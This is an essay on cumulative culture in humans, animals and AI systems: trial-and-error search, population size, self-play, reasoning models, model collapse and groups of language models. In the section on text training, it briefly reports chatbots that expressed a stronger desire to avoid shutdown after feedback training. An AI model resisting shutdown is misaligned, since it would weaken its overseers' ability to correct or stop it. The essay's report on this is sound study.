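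The modern kayak keel grew out of a reasoned experiment, but the version that worked was an accident. When guns reached West Greenland, hunters found that a kayak veered off course before they could pick up a gun and aim. In 1824 a respected hunter called Jens Reimer began looking for a solution. He trailed a line behind his kayak, which didn't help, and then fixed a wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a European ship's rudder. The plate was noisy and tended to come loose. Younger hunters still copied it, but did it so badly that they hid their plates below the waterline out of embarrassment. This happened to steady the kayak enough for shooting. Over the next 50 years, other hunters refined the hidden plate into the modern keel.

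### Why billions of guesses would not be enough

Even if technology can improve without much understanding, it probably needs some, because random trial and error would be too slow even for a large population. Suppose that making a device takes 20 steps, with ten options at each, and that only one sequence works. There are 10²⁰ possible sequences. If eight billion people each tried a new one every minute, they would need more than 20,000 years to try them all. With 30 steps, they would need more than 200 trillion years.

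The search is so slow because nobody learns anything from a partly correct attempt. If people could tell after each step whether it was correct, one person could find the whole sequence in at most 200 tries. Cultural evolution works best in cases like this, where every intermediate version is useful. Similarly, Boyd and colleagues argue that about half of all small random changes to a fairly good bow will improve it, but a large random change almost never will. But many useful things have no useful half-finished version, and finding them takes somebody who can guess which options are worth trying.

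In *The foundations of the human cultural niche*, Derex and Boyd (2015) measured how much such guesses contribute. They gave 300 students in Arizona a 45-minute computer game in which players combined materials to make tools, used the tools to cut and decorate logs, and built a totem pole from the logs. Players started with 209 possible combinations and had 1,000 after four discoveries. They needed at least eight discoveries to make even a basic log. Some students played alone, and others could see what the rest of their group had made and how. The researchers also ran bots that combined materials at random.

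| Average score | Alone | In groups of six |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Random bots | 51 | 99 |
| People | 181 | 1,461 |

Sharing discoveries roughly doubled the bots' scores but multiplied people's scores by eight. People playing alone scored nearly twice as high as bots in groups. People's guesses were far from random even at the beginning, when 60 people playing alone tried only 20 different combinations between them.

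These results probably overstate how much both reasoning and groups help. The students already knew what axes and trees were, so even someone playing "alone" used knowledge from other people. Derex and Boyd expect that reasoning would help less with something as hard to understand as a kayak. A group of six also does six times as much work in 45 minutes as one person, and nobody tested how a lone player would do with six times as long. Still, the interaction between reasoning and being in a group is large. Good guesses led to discoveries that players could share, and those discoveries helped others make better guesses.

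Using a computer model, Winters (2019) similarly found in *Escaping optimization traps* that individual innovation started cumulative culture and learning within the group sustained it over long periods.

### Do larger populations have better technology?

If people in a group get ideas from one another, a larger group should have more ideas. Henrich and Muthukrishna (2023), in *What Makes Us Smart?*, call a community that shares ideas a "collective brain" and argue that innovation depends mostly on how many people it has, how well connected they are, and how differently they think. On this view, the same person will seem more creative in a larger community.

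In 2004 Henrich had published a model of why size should matter. Suppose that everyone in a generation tries to copy its most skilled member. Most of them do worse, falling short by an average amount a, but some do better than others, and b measures how much their results vary. In a population of N people, the best learner will be better than the average one by about b × ln N, where ln is the natural logarithm. The next generation copies that learner and again falls short by a, so the average skill changes by

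b × ln N − a

per generation. Skill grows only if N is larger than e^(a/b). If the average shortfall is six times b, a population needs just over 400 people to avoid losing the skill. If it is seven times b, it needs about 1,100. A difficult skill can therefore die out in a small population that would keep a simple one. The logarithm also means that growth brings diminishing returns, since each doubling of the population adds the same amount.

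Henrich applied the model to Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia more than 10,000 years ago. A few thousand people lived there when Europeans arrived, and their equipment was far simpler than that of people on the mainland. Archaeologists have found older bone tools and fish remains, but the Tasmanians had apparently stopped making such tools and catching fish several thousand years before Europeans arrived. Henrich argues that the isolated population was too small to keep its harder skills.

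Krist Vaesen and colleagues disputed this whole line of argument in 2016. Among other things, they objected that the model assumes everyone learns from the most skilled person in the population. In many small societies people learn crafts mainly from their parents, and then the size of the wider population matters much less. They also argued that the historical evidence is weak. Population estimates for the distant past are poor, and comparisons of recent hunter-gatherers have generally found that the richness of their toolkits depends on the environment and little or not at all on population size. The Tasmanians may have given up some tools because they no longer needed them, or given up fish because seals and shellfish provided more food for the effort.

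The objection about parents has a partial answer. People may learn the basics from a parent and then pick up improvements from an expert, and Boyd and colleagues report that Fijian women learn food taboos selectively from prestigious women. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd also found that larger populations on islands in Oceania had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. But their sample contained only ten societies, and Tasmania is a single case with several possible explanations. The Polar Inuit are clearer evidence that groups can lose useful skills, though they lost theirs because an epidemic killed the experts, not through gradual loss in a small population.

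There is more evidence from richer societies. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite an analysis of American patents from 1880 to 1940, in which counties with more people produced more inventions per person, and more still if their residents had varied backgrounds. Among people with the same surname, those in more diverse counties also patented more. Because inventive people may have moved to such counties, the researchers also used immigration that depended on accidents such as where railway companies had laid track. In the totem pole game, groups of three averaged 774 points, about halfway between lone players and groups of six.

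But more connection isn't always better, because if everyone can see everyone else's work, they may all adopt the first decent solution and stop looking for others. Henrich and Muthukrishna cite electric cars, which made up more than a third of American car production in 1900 but almost vanished after Henry Ford's Model T beat them on price and range. Derex and Boyd limited the connections between six players. These players averaged 1,275 points, not clearly different from the fully connected groups, but all of them built a totem pole, compared with 87 percent of players in fully connected groups.

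### Animals that learn what they didn't invent

In 2011, Boyd and colleagues wrote that there were no convincing cases of other animals building up complex behaviour that an individual couldn't learn alone. If they were right, cumulative culture might be what sets humans apart.

Dean, Kendal and colleagues, in *Identification of the Social and Cognitive Processes Underlying Human Cumulative Culture* (2012), used a puzzle box to study how human culture accumulates. The box had three stages, each harder and better rewarded than the last. They gave it to groups of chimpanzees, capuchin monkeys, and children aged three and four. After 30 hours, only one of 33 chimpanzees had reached the last stage, and no capuchin ever did. In five of the eight groups of children, at least two children reached it within two and a half hours. The children taught one another with words, copied one another's actions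 and shared rewards, and those who received more of this help got further.

The children may have beaten the chimpanzees partly because they are better at solving boxes, not only because of their social skills. *Skills and motivations underlying children's cumulative cultural learning* reports that some children reached the last stage even when they had the box to themselves, so the box didn't require more than one child could do alone. In Discover's *Why humans stand on giant shoulders, but chimps and monkeys don’t*, the primatologist Victoria Horner also cautions that the results don't show that chimpanzees completely lack cumulative culture.

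Two experiments in 2024 tested whether animals can learn from others what they fail to invent. In *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate* (van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues, 2024), researchers gave two groups of chimpanzees at a sanctuary in Zambia a kind of vending machine. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open while putting the ball in, and push it shut. In three months, none of the 66 chimpanzees managed this. The researchers then trained one female in each group and let the others watch her. Fourteen of them learned to do it, each after watching at least nine successful attempts. Another, Renate, watched 406 and never learned.

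Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, did something similar with bees. Their box held sugar water under a lid. A bee had to push a blue tab aside, for no reward, before it could push a red tab that turned the lid. Two colonies had access to closed boxes for 12 days and a third for 24, and no bee opened one. The researchers took about two days to train a demonstrator, and succeeded only when they temporarily put a reward behind the blue tab. Of 15 untrained bees that foraged alongside a demonstrator, five learned to open the box without ever receiving that extra reward.

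The results count against the claim that only humans can learn from others what they can't discover alone. They don't rule out that a chimpanzee or bee could eventually have made the discovery alone, since three months is a small part of a chimpanzee's life. In both experiments, people designed the solution and taught it to the first animal, so the bees passed on a two-step trick that no bee had invented. If copying were enough, these animals would have the beginnings of a technology, but they seem to lack a steady supply of new ideas worth copying.

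Other animals make improvements too. When researchers repeatedly replaced one member of a pair of homing pigeons with a newcomer, the pairs found more efficient routes than birds that flew alone or always with the same partner. ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) adds that humpback whale songs spread between groups and grow more complex over time. But a pigeon's route can improve only until it is a straight line.

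*Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative* (Morgan and Feldman, 2024) compares human culture with animal cultures and with two other forms of inheritance: epigenetic inheritance, in which parents pass on chemical changes that affect how genes work, and parental effects, such as the effect of a mother's diet on her young. It concludes that accumulation and accurate copying also occur in other species, but that the process eventually runs into limits there. Human culture, Morgan told SciTechDaily, "never has to stop".

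The proposal fits the pigeons and the whales, but it mostly describes the difference without explaining it. It is also difficult to test, because nobody can observe that a process will never stop. One plausible cause is language. Pinker estimates that an English speaker can easily produce or understand at least 10²⁰ different sentences, so people can pass on a technique that nobody has described before. Another is the ability to plan a long series of steps, each useful only because it leads to a later one. Both would help a group accumulate knowledge, and both depend on what individual minds can do.

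How far culture explains human power therefore depends on whether we compare people today with earlier people or with chimpanzees. People today can do far more than people could 10,000 years ago, with brains that have hardly changed, so nearly all of that difference must come from what groups have accumulated. Chimpanzees differ from people in both culture and individual ability. These differences reinforce each other, as sharing and reasoning did in the totem pole game, so comparing the two species can't show that culture matters more than individual intelligence.

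## Do the reasons humans need culture apply to machines?

Humans depend on culture partly because of the limits of their bodies. A bigger brain is a burden, everyone dies within a few decades, and people can pass on what they know only slowly, by talking, writing and showing. A machine might escape all three limits and so need culture less. But it might still need other minds for reasons unrelated to bodies, for example because rivals keep setting it new problems.

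### Costly brains, short lives and slow channels

Muthukrishna and colleagues assumed rather than measured that the risk from an empty brain rises with the square of its size. They reasoned that larger brains need more calories, make birth harder, take longer to develop and are harder to organize. They also tried an exponential function and found no important difference.

Calories alone don't clearly justify the assumption of an escalating burden. *Scaling of Brain Metabolism with a Fixed Energy Budget per Neuron* (Herculano-Houzel, 2011) compared six species of rodents and primates, including humans, and found that glucose use per neuron varied by only 40 percent. A brain's energy use therefore rises roughly in proportion to its number of neurons. *Global and regional brain metabolic scaling and its functional consequences* (Karbowski, 2007) found that energy use rises with brain volume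 to the power of 0.86, so a brain twice as large uses about 80 percent more energy. A proportional increase could still become steadily more dangerous for an animal that struggles to find food. Otherwise, the escalating burden has to come from things like birth and slow development, which machines don't go through. Machines do have organizational problems, since thousands of chips have to exchange data during training.

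Death is a more obvious difference. The online essay *Does human evolution imply a sharp left turn from AIs?* estimates that a brain making two updates per second makes about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation. Even if only one ten-thousandth of what each generation learns survives in its culture, culture would advance about 100,000 times faster than genetic evolution. These inputs are guesses, but they suggest that a species can gain a lot by saving a tiny share of what its members learn, even though it loses most of it. The owner of a trained AI model can save everything the model has learned and run it for as long as suitable hardware exists.

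Machines can also pass on what they have learned much more completely and accurately than a teacher can. Copying a model's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, transfers everything it has learned with practically no loss. But this works only between models of the same design. Models with different designs have to exchange text or other data, as people do.

Perfect copying doesn't remove every advantage of a group. *We don't understand what happened with culture enough*, a reply to the essay about evolution, describes culture as a search that many brains carry out in parallel and that continues after they die. On this view, people benefit both from trying different things at the same time and from remembering what worked. A million copies of one model would remember everything, but they might all make the same bad guess. Their owner could make them less alike through different instructions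 or further training, but then they would start to resemble a society.

Culture isn't the only way to evolve a large brain, even for animals whose brains use a lot of energy and whose lives are short. In the model behind the cultural brain hypothesis, large brains can also evolve with very little social learning when the environment is rich and individuals learn well alone. Basava, Bendixen and colleagues (2026), in *Ecological not social factors explain brain size in cephalopods*, tested this on 79 species of octopus, squid and cuttlefish. Species that live in shallow water or on the seafloor had larger brains, while sociality made no clear difference. The researchers, who include Muthukrishna, don't claim to have shown what caused this, but their results fit the idea that a species can evolve large brains without social living if its members learn well enough alone and its environment is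 rich enough.

### One large mind or many small ones

An online post argued that the cultural brain simulation makes sudden jumps in AI more plausible. Evolution arrived at a combination of individual and social learning, and human abilities then grew very quickly. If AI developers found a similar combination, AI abilities might also grow very quickly.

The AI safety researcher Rohin Shah doubted that AI would need both social and individual learning. He argued that social learning is useful in the simulation because brain size is limited and individuals die. An AI doesn't have to die, and he thought the cost of a larger model would grow only in proportion to its size. If so, developers would do better to concentrate on individual learning.

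Shah supported this with a simple comparison of effort. Suppose there are 100 units of useful knowledge to discover. If effort rises with the square of the number of units one brain discovers, a single brain needs 10,000 units of effort to find them all. If 100 brains find one unit each, they need 100 units of effort in total, plus the effort of sharing what they found. But if effort rises linearly, a single mind also needs only 100, and splitting up the work saves nothing.

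How widely it is worth splitting the work depends on how much effort sharing takes. Suppose m minds each discover N/m units, and each mind in a group also spends effort s on sharing. The total effort is N²/m + sm if the effort of discovery is quadratic in the number of units each mind discovers, and N + sm if it is linear. The table gives the totals for 100 units when s is 4.

| Number of minds | Total if cost rises with the square | Total if cost is linear |
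| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 10,000 | 100 |
| 10 | 1,040 | 140 |
| 50 | 400 | 300 |
| 100 | 500 | 500 |

The group of 50 uses one twenty-fifth of the resources the lone mind does if resource use grows quadratically. If it grows linearly, the lone mind always uses the least, because sharing takes resources and brings no benefit.

The comparison leaves out the cost of storing knowledge. Shah assumes that each brain can take in everything the others have found with a unit or two of extra learning. In the simulation, an individual can't know more than its brain can hold, so a brain that holds all 100 units is as large and costly as the lone discoverer's. A hundred brains can stay small only if each keeps its own piece of knowledge and relies on the others for the rest. So quadratic costs seem to be a better explanation for specialization than for copying. Muthukrishna and colleagues suggest that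 dividing up information lets a society's knowledge keep growing once brains can't get any bigger.

The post's author replied that social learning would be much more useful if hardware were scarce. Shah answered that scarcity raises the price of every unit without changing the shape of the cost curve, so one large mind would still be the better choice. That is right if hardware is merely expensive, but not if there is a limit on how large a computer can be. If the largest available computer can support only ten units, discovering 100 units takes ten minds.

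AI developers do face ceilings of this kind, but the ceilings keep rising. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* (October 2025) reports an estimate that OpenAI had about 500,000 advanced chips at the start of that year. Each earlier GPT model had been about 100 times larger than the one before. Continuing that trend would have taken about half of those chips for three months, when the company also needed them for experiments and running its products.

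### How the cost of training grows

Whether the resources a model needs grow linearly with its knowledge depends on what we count as a unit of knowledge. *Physics of Language Models* (2024) measures knowledge capacity in bits per parameter, so a model with 100 million parameters that stores 220 million bits has a capacity of 2.2. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (Li, 2026) reports that studies find about 2 to 4 bits per parameter, and that total capacity grows in proportion to model size. This supports Shah as far as storage is concerned.

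Training, by contrast, takes computing roughly proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the amount of data, so doubling both takes about four times as much computing. This growth is quadratic, as in the simulation, but a developer has to train the model only once and can then copy it, while every human child has to grow a brain and learn from the beginning.

Gaining knowledge seems to require even larger increases in model size if we count correct answers. Li wrote 1,400 factual questions at seven levels of obscurity and used them to test 93 models ranging from 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. Scores rose with the logarithm of size, so each tenfold increase in parameters added about the same number of percentage points. Li's explanation is that a few facts appear all over the web while most appear hardly anywhere, so each further gain requires a model to remember rarer facts.

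Reasoning doesn't follow this pattern. Li cites an estimate that models' ability per parameter on standard tests doubles about every three and a half months, so a model from 2026 can match one ten times its size from 2023. Among 100 models with known release dates, Li found no clear improvement of this kind in recall of obscure facts. If this is right, developers keep finding ways to fit more skill into a model of a given size, but not more facts. This matters less for a machine than for an animal, because a machine can keep facts in a database.

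A bigger problem with Shah's comparison is that both sides treat knowledge as equal units that different minds can find separately. OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026, gives some reason to doubt this. OpenAI tracks how badly its models predict the next piece of text in the company's own code, so lower scores are better. GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and could hold a fluent conversation. GPT-4, at about 0.91, could make productive use of step-by-step reasoning. Strong abilities in mathematics and cybersecurity appeared below 0.8, and groundbreaking mathematical results began with a model at about 0.76. Nobody knew in advance which abilities would appear at which score.

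If finding a proof takes a mind that scores 0.76, a hundred weaker minds that score 0.99 might never find it, however easily they shared ideas. OpenAI didn't test this, and a large group of weaker models might do better than expected. But if some abilities appear only in a sufficiently capable mind, one large mind could be the better choice even when the resources it needs rise with the square of its size.

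The amount of computing needed for a given ability also keeps changing. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, by the blogger thezvi, points out that GPT-5.2 scored little better on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, than GPT-4 had almost three years earlier. Most of OpenAI's progress in that period came from further training after a model had learned to predict text, especially training it to reason. GPT-5 even used less computing to learn to predict text than the model before it, according to Transformer. Yet Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found strong evidence of acceleration in three of four measures of ability, and attributes it to reasoning models. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the shape of OpenAI's perplexity graph partly reflects how the company measured it, which thezvi thinks is possible but unlikely.

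Shah's premise is too simple, because the resources needed for training often grow faster than linearly and don't follow any fixed curve. I expect his conclusion to hold up better, since it also rests on the fact that machines don't die and can be copied perfectly. But he was comparing how much effort discovery takes, and a lone mind also needs something to discover.

### Running out of new problems

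Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues (2023) argue in *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* that a lone learner will eventually stop getting new data. They begin with models that learn from a fixed collection of text or images. For example, a model trained on everything people knew before the double-slit experiment, which helped lead to quantum physics, could not have predicted its result.

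An AI can instead gather its own data through reinforcement learning, in which it tries actions and training strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. In a small, unchanging world, the learner settles on a few rewarding habits and repeats them, so it sees nothing new and stops improving. In a large world, the useful behaviours may be so complicated that it never finds one by chance. Developers can reward curiosity, but exploring takes time away from improving what already works, and somebody still has to decide which direction to explore.

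Other agents can help with this because they change the world each of them faces. As cheetahs get faster, gazelles have to get faster too, which puts more pressure on the cheetahs. Crowding pushes some individuals to look for food the rest have ignored. A beginner that trained only against a grandmaster would lose every game and get no hint of which moves were better. Against another beginner, it would win some games, and the opposition would get harder as both improved. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues think human culture adds much more, because language lets people share discoveries and build on them.

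The double-slit example doesn't show that a machine needs company. Physicists with colleagues couldn't have predicted the result either. They had to do the experiment, and a lone machine with a laboratory could have done it too. The argument that others help give research direction is more persuasive. A lone machine could run millions of experiments and learn little from most of them, whereas competitors and colleagues tend to draw attention to problems that are hard but solvable.

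But rivals don't supply new problems for ever. Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues report that in a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, the range of good strategies shrinks as players get better, until only a small set remains that beat one another in a circle, as in rock, paper, scissors. Experience then gets repetitive again. They expect more from settings with several agents who can cooperate as well as compete. AlphaStar, which came to rival champion players of the video game StarCraft II, trained against several separate pools of opponents, each of which forced it to deal with particular strategies.

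Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues acknowledge that each mechanism alone has brought only partial success in machines, and that existing systems of many agents still don't build one innovation on another as people do. AI systems can learn by imitation, but only behaviour that somebody else has already discovered. The researchers think that combining all the mechanisms is more likely to work, which is a reasonable guess, but nobody has shown that other agents are necessary.

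### Generalizing from one example

Human culture is the main example of minds building on one another's inventions without any obvious end, but it is difficult to generalize from such a case. In *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026), the lawyer Subhomoy Bakshi accepts that humans are the only known example of general intelligence and warns against treating that one example as a definition. Each of the 23 requirements Bakshi lists is therefore supposed to be something any general intelligence would need, not just something people happen to have.

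One of the requirements is cultural transmission. Bakshi argues that current AI systems have the products of human culture but don't take part in the process. A model may have been trained on centuries of court judgments, but it has never decided a dispute and had later judges cite or limit its decision. Bakshi concludes that even what we call an individual's intelligence depends on a collective.

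Cultural transmission seems unlikely to pass the test of necessity. Bakshi's evidence includes small human populations that lost their technologies and the way common law develops. All of it comes from humans, and the test is meant to guard against generalizing from that single example. Bakshi defines general intelligence as the capacity to acquire and use skills in any domain, given enough time and information. A machine that got its information from the human record might meet that definition without contributing to the record. Bakshi admits that it is harder to show that participating in culture is necessary than to show that its products are, and that the evidence supports only a more moderate claim about the kind of intelligence found in human civilization.

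The factual claim is also getting out of date. Bakshi says that as of early 2026 no deployed system took part in cultural transmission in the relevant sense, but by November OpenAI was reporting that AI had contributed meaningfully to the design of its most recent models.

The same caution applies to Shah. Even if culture was a way around the limits of human bodies, a mind without those limits might still need it, because machines may have limits of their own that no animal has. To find out, we need to look at machines that had to learn without human examples.

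### From board games to reasoning

The Go program AlphaGo, built by Google's AI company DeepMind, learned partly from records of human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero (2017), started with only the rules and improved by self-play. It beat the version of AlphaGo that had defeated the champion Lee Sedol. AlphaZero then used the same approach to reach superhuman strength in Go, chess and the Japanese game shogi.

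People had been building up knowledge of Go for well over a thousand years. AlphaGo Zero rediscovered much of it and went beyond it without seeing any human games. This shows that, in at least one domain, a machine can recreate the results of cumulative culture without learning from others. But board games are unusually easy domains for this because the rules never change, a computer can easily play as many games as it needs, and the winner is always clear.

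Later work has tried to do something similar for reasoning. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek described a model that it had trained to reason without showing it any worked examples. *Absolute Zero* (Zhao, Wu and colleagues, 2025) explains that this "zero" approach starts with a base model, which has learned to predict text but has had no further training. The model tries to solve problems and gets a reward when its final answer is right, so it has to find its own way of reasoning. People still collect the questions and the correct answers.

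Zhao and colleagues wanted to do without the questions too. In their Absolute Zero Reasoner, a single model sets the problems and solves them. Each problem involves a program, an input and an output. For example, if the program doubles a number and adds one, the input 3 gives the output 7. The model practises three kinds of task:

- It gets the program and the input, and has to predict the output.
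- It gets the program and the output, and has to find an input that would produce it.
- It gets examples of inputs and outputs, and has to write the program.

Ordinary software runs each program to check that the problem is valid and the answer is correct. The model also gets a reward for setting good problems. It earns nothing for a problem that it solves on every attempt or on none. Otherwise the reward is 1 minus its success rate, so a problem that it solves in two attempts out of eight earns 0.75. This encourages hard but solvable problems, which is much of what Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues want rivals to provide.

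Zhao and colleagues report that their system scored an average of 1.8 points higher on coding and mathematics than earlier "zero" models, even though some of those had trained on tens of thousands of problems that people had selected. Practice on coding tasks also raised mathematics scores, by 10.9 points for one model with seven billion parameters and by 15.2 for another that had started out specialized in code. Models that had trained on code problems chosen by experts gained only 0.65 points in mathematics on average.

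"Zero data" is a misleading description, however, because people had already supplied a great deal.

| | AlphaZero | DeepSeek's "zero" training | Absolute Zero Reasoner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base model trained on human text | No | Yes | Yes |
| Worked examples | None | None | None for the reasoning stage |
| Source of problems | Games against itself | People | The model, within three types of task |
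| Check on success | The rules of the game | Correct answers that people supplied | Software that runs the programs |

People also designed the learning methods, the rewards and the programming language. The base model matters most, because it had already learned language, mathematics and programming from what people had written. In the Absolute Zero experiments, larger base models improved more. Coding models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters gained 5.7, 10.2 and 13.2 points. That might be because the larger ones had absorbed more from people, or because they had more capacity to learn.

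How much AI systems owe to human text depends on what reinforcement learning does to a base model. OpenAI describes it as drawing out abilities latent in the model. If that is right, these systems' reasoning comes mainly from human text, and practice only makes it usable. But GPT-5.2 was far more capable than GPT-4 while being little better at predicting text, so training after the prediction stage must have added a lot in practice. It may be impossible to draw a clear line between bringing out an ability and creating one. For example, the skill of a person who learns the rules of algebra and then practises alone for ten years comes from both the teaching and the practice.

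None of these systems is both general and free of human examples. AlphaZero had no human examples, but it had to train separately for each game and could do nothing else. The reasoning models handle a wide range of subjects, but most of that range comes from their base models. Their further practice also works best where software can check the answer, which it can't do for questions such as whether a peace treaty will last or whether a joke is funny.

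This might mean that general intelligence needs culture, or only that it needs a lot of varied experience and the human record is by far the cheapest source. We can't tell which from the systems built so far. Developers have little reason to find out, because they would have to spend a great deal of money to recreate what they can get from existing text. The lack of a general AI that learned without people is therefore weak evidence that nobody could build one.

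### Is self-play social?

Duéñez-Guzmán and colleagues treat self-play as an example of how other agents help a learner. An opponent that improves does provide a steady supply of harder problems. But in AlphaZero's games, the same network played both sides, so both had the same knowledge and neither could teach the other anything. If social learning means learning from others, self-play looks more like a chess player turning the board around and playing against herself, which is useful practice but doesn't expose her to anyone else's ideas.

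AlphaStar is closer to a society, because its opponents had different strategies and it had to learn to deal with ones it might never have tried itself. A group of models with different training or information would be closer still. There is no sharp line between practicing alone and learning from others, but the difference depends on whether the other players know or do something the learner doesn't.

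Whether self-play counts as social matters less to the argument about solitary AI than one might expect. If it doesn't count, then AlphaZero surpassed the knowledge of Go that human players had built up by learning alone. If it does, a machine can get social learning from playing itself, so keeping it away from people and other AI systems wouldn't make it solitary.

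## Are today's AI systems solitary?

AlphaZero learned without any human games, but most of the AI systems people talk to today are language models, which learn from plenty of human data. It is less clear whether they have peers. Developers increasingly run them in groups, but even a thousand copies of one model in constant communication may exchange little new information.

### What a language model gets from people

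A language model learns by predicting how a text continues, and training adjusts its parameters to make the real continuation more likely. If the text describes how to soak the poison out of a root, the adjustments will tend to store which root it is and how long to soak it. The people who worked out the method, perhaps over generations, need not know that the model exists. The model trains on hundreds of billions of words, more human writing than anyone could read in a lifetime.

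When a student asks a chatbot to explain a proof, knowledge passes from the people who wrote about the proof, through the model, to the student. *Machine Culture*, by Brinkmann, Baumann and colleagues, defines social learning widely enough to include this, and uses "machine culture" to mean culture that machines transmit or generate. By this definition, the model is a link in cultural transmission, whether or not it belongs to a society.

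Farrell, Gopnik and colleagues (2025), in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, compare such models to print, markets and bureaucracies, and argue that we shouldn't think of them as intelligent agents. A market price summarizes what countless buyers and sellers know, leaving out most of the detail, and a language model does something similar for text. On this view, someone who asks a chatbot for help with a job application is really dealing with thousands of earlier applicants. An intelligent agent, by contrast, acts on a changing world, revises its beliefs as evidence comes in, and sets itself new goals. Shalizi (2025), one of the four authors, calls language models a new form of information retrieval more than minds. *AI as Social Technology*, a later essay that builds on the article, describes it as a category error to see them as developing into self-motivated agents.

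Calling language models a cultural technology seems a good description of where their knowledge comes from, but a weaker argument about what they can do. Farrell and colleagues accept that an artificial agent is possible in principle, but they wrote in March 2025 that all such systems were very far from the relevant human abilities. Developers now routinely give language models tools and let them act in many steps, so a model can run a program and change its plan if the program fails. The mathematical results that OpenAI reported in 2026 are also hard to describe as retrieval, because nobody had written the proofs before. A system can also be both a cultural technology and an agent, just as a lawyer is an agent even though nearly everything she knows about the law comes from other people.

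If Farrell and colleagues are right that a language model is a new kind of library, then the model certainly has culture, so their view doesn't support the premise that a solitary AI has none.

### Reading the record and belonging to a culture

Some of what people know has never been recorded. An Inuit seal hunter had to learn how the ice around a breathing hole should feel, and a written account can convey only part of that. Developers also train most models mainly on mainstream Western knowledge and English-language sources, as Sahin points out. Farrell and colleagues note that models tend to be least accurate about situations that are rare in their data or entirely new. These gaps matter most for physical skills and small communities, and probably much less for mathematics, software or law, where people do most of their work in writing.

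A model learning from text also gets no correction. When relatives misunderstand a home-signer's gesture, the child changes it, but a text can't react to a model that has misread it. Developers partly make up for this by paying people to rate a model's answers and training it to produce the kind they prefer. These ratings are feedback from people, but raters can reward the wrong things. Brinkmann and colleagues cite chatbots that expressed a stronger desire to avoid shutdown after such training, which the developers hadn't intended.

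A model's parameters normally stop changing when its training ends, so it learns of later events only if someone supplies the text or lets it search. Unless it can save notes, it loses what it has read when the conversation ends. Developers can train a new model on more recent text, but machines now write a growing share of that text. A model tends to favour common ideas over rare ones, so a new model trained on its output will see even fewer rare ones. If each generation halved the share of texts with some unusual idea, an idea that began in one text in 100 would appear in only one in 3,200 after five generations. Researchers call this narrowing "model collapse". Brinkmann and colleagues think human writing may prove crucial for preventing it, though they expect that machines could find their own ways to preserve variety.

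A machine can also contribute to a culture without belonging to it. Brinkmann and colleagues describe research showing that, by one measure, the quality of professional Go players' decisions hardly improved between 1950 and 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. The players copied the program, but they also began to play moves unlike both its moves and those of earlier players. AlphaGo played no part in what people then did with its ideas.

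### What copies can do and what they lack

When the owner of a trained model copies it exactly, so little is lost that a skill can pass down a practically unlimited chain of copies.

Copies can also merge what they learn. During training, developers often run many copies of a model on different examples. Each copy computes how its parameters should change, and the system applies the average of these changes to every copy. If 1,000 copies each process 1,000 examples, every copy learns from all million, although averaging may weaken what one copy learned from an unusual example. Developers can also average the parameters of copies that have trained separately, which works best if the copies started as the same model and their parameters are still similar.

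Copies that are already running can share memory more simply, by writing to the same files or passing on a full transcript of what they did. But a model can only take in a limited amount of text at once, and someone has to set up the sharing. Two people talking to the same chatbot on the same day are usually talking to two copies that learn nothing from each other.

The copies also share blind spots. Their answers still vary because language models usually choose words partly at random, but discussion can make the answers more alike. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) had five copies of a small language model debate multiple-choice questions for three rounds. The copies ended up unanimous and wrong on 16.4 percent of the questions, compared with 2.4 percent when the model gave five independent answers. The debate was about as accurate overall as a vote among independent answers, so its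 main harm was to make wrong answers look more trustworthy.

Some simple algebra shows when discussion hurts. Suppose that in each round, a copy with the wrong answer switches to the right one with probability a, and a copy with the right answer switches to a wrong one with probability b. If a share p of the copies is right, that share changes in one round by

(1 − p)a − pb,

which is negative whenever p is greater than a/(a + b). If a is 0.2 and b is 0.1, the threshold is two-thirds. Copies that start out 50 percent accurate gain 5 points from a round of discussion, while copies that start out 80 percent accurate lose 4. The formula assumes that these probabilities don't depend on how many of the others are right, which is unrealistic for copies that conform to a majority.

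Mixing different models should help because they make different mistakes, but only if at least one model is right and the others can tell that it is. In an exploratory test, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi combined two models and found that their errors overlapped less, but the accuracy of their joint vote rose by only 0.3 points.

### Do groups of AI systems develop a culture?

In *Artificial Generational Intelligence*, Cook, Lu and colleagues (2024) tested whether artificial learners can build on one another's progress. They used three small tasks: guessing a long sequence of digits, finding objects on a grid in the right order, and planning a short route between cities whose positions were at least partly hidden. Learners in each new generation trained alongside the best performer from the previous one. They could see what it did but got no reward for imitating it. They saw it less often as training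 went on, and by the end each learner was on its own.

These generations did better on all three tasks than a single learner with the same total amount of experience. In the version of the digit task where every generation trained from scratch, the second generation outperformed a lone learner that had trained for as long as five generations combined. The lone learner had settled too early on habits from its first experiences. This bears on Rohin Shah's argument that machines need culture less because they don't die. A learner that never starts afresh can get stuck, and a newcomer that learns from its predecessor can keep the knowledge without the bad habits. But resetting part of the lone learner's network also helped, so a single machine can get some of this benefit without successors.

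In another version, the agents first practised alongside an expert that made deliberate errors. When the expert was too accurate, the agents later accumulated less improvement, apparently because they relied on copying and explored too little. This is a small-scale example of Whiten's worry that copying can replace thinking. The study shows that machines can improve cumulatively, but not how far this could go, because the tasks were very simple and the experimenters chose which performer each generation would watch.

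Language models can form conventions too. Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2024), in *Emergent Social Conventions and Collective Bias in LLM Populations*, ran groups of 24 agents, all copies of one model. At each step, two random agents each picked a letter from a list of ten. They gained points if the letters matched and lost points otherwise. Each agent could see only its own last five encounters and was not told that it belonged to a group. With three of the four models tested, the whole group settled on the same letter within about 15 rounds. Groups of 200 also reached agreement.

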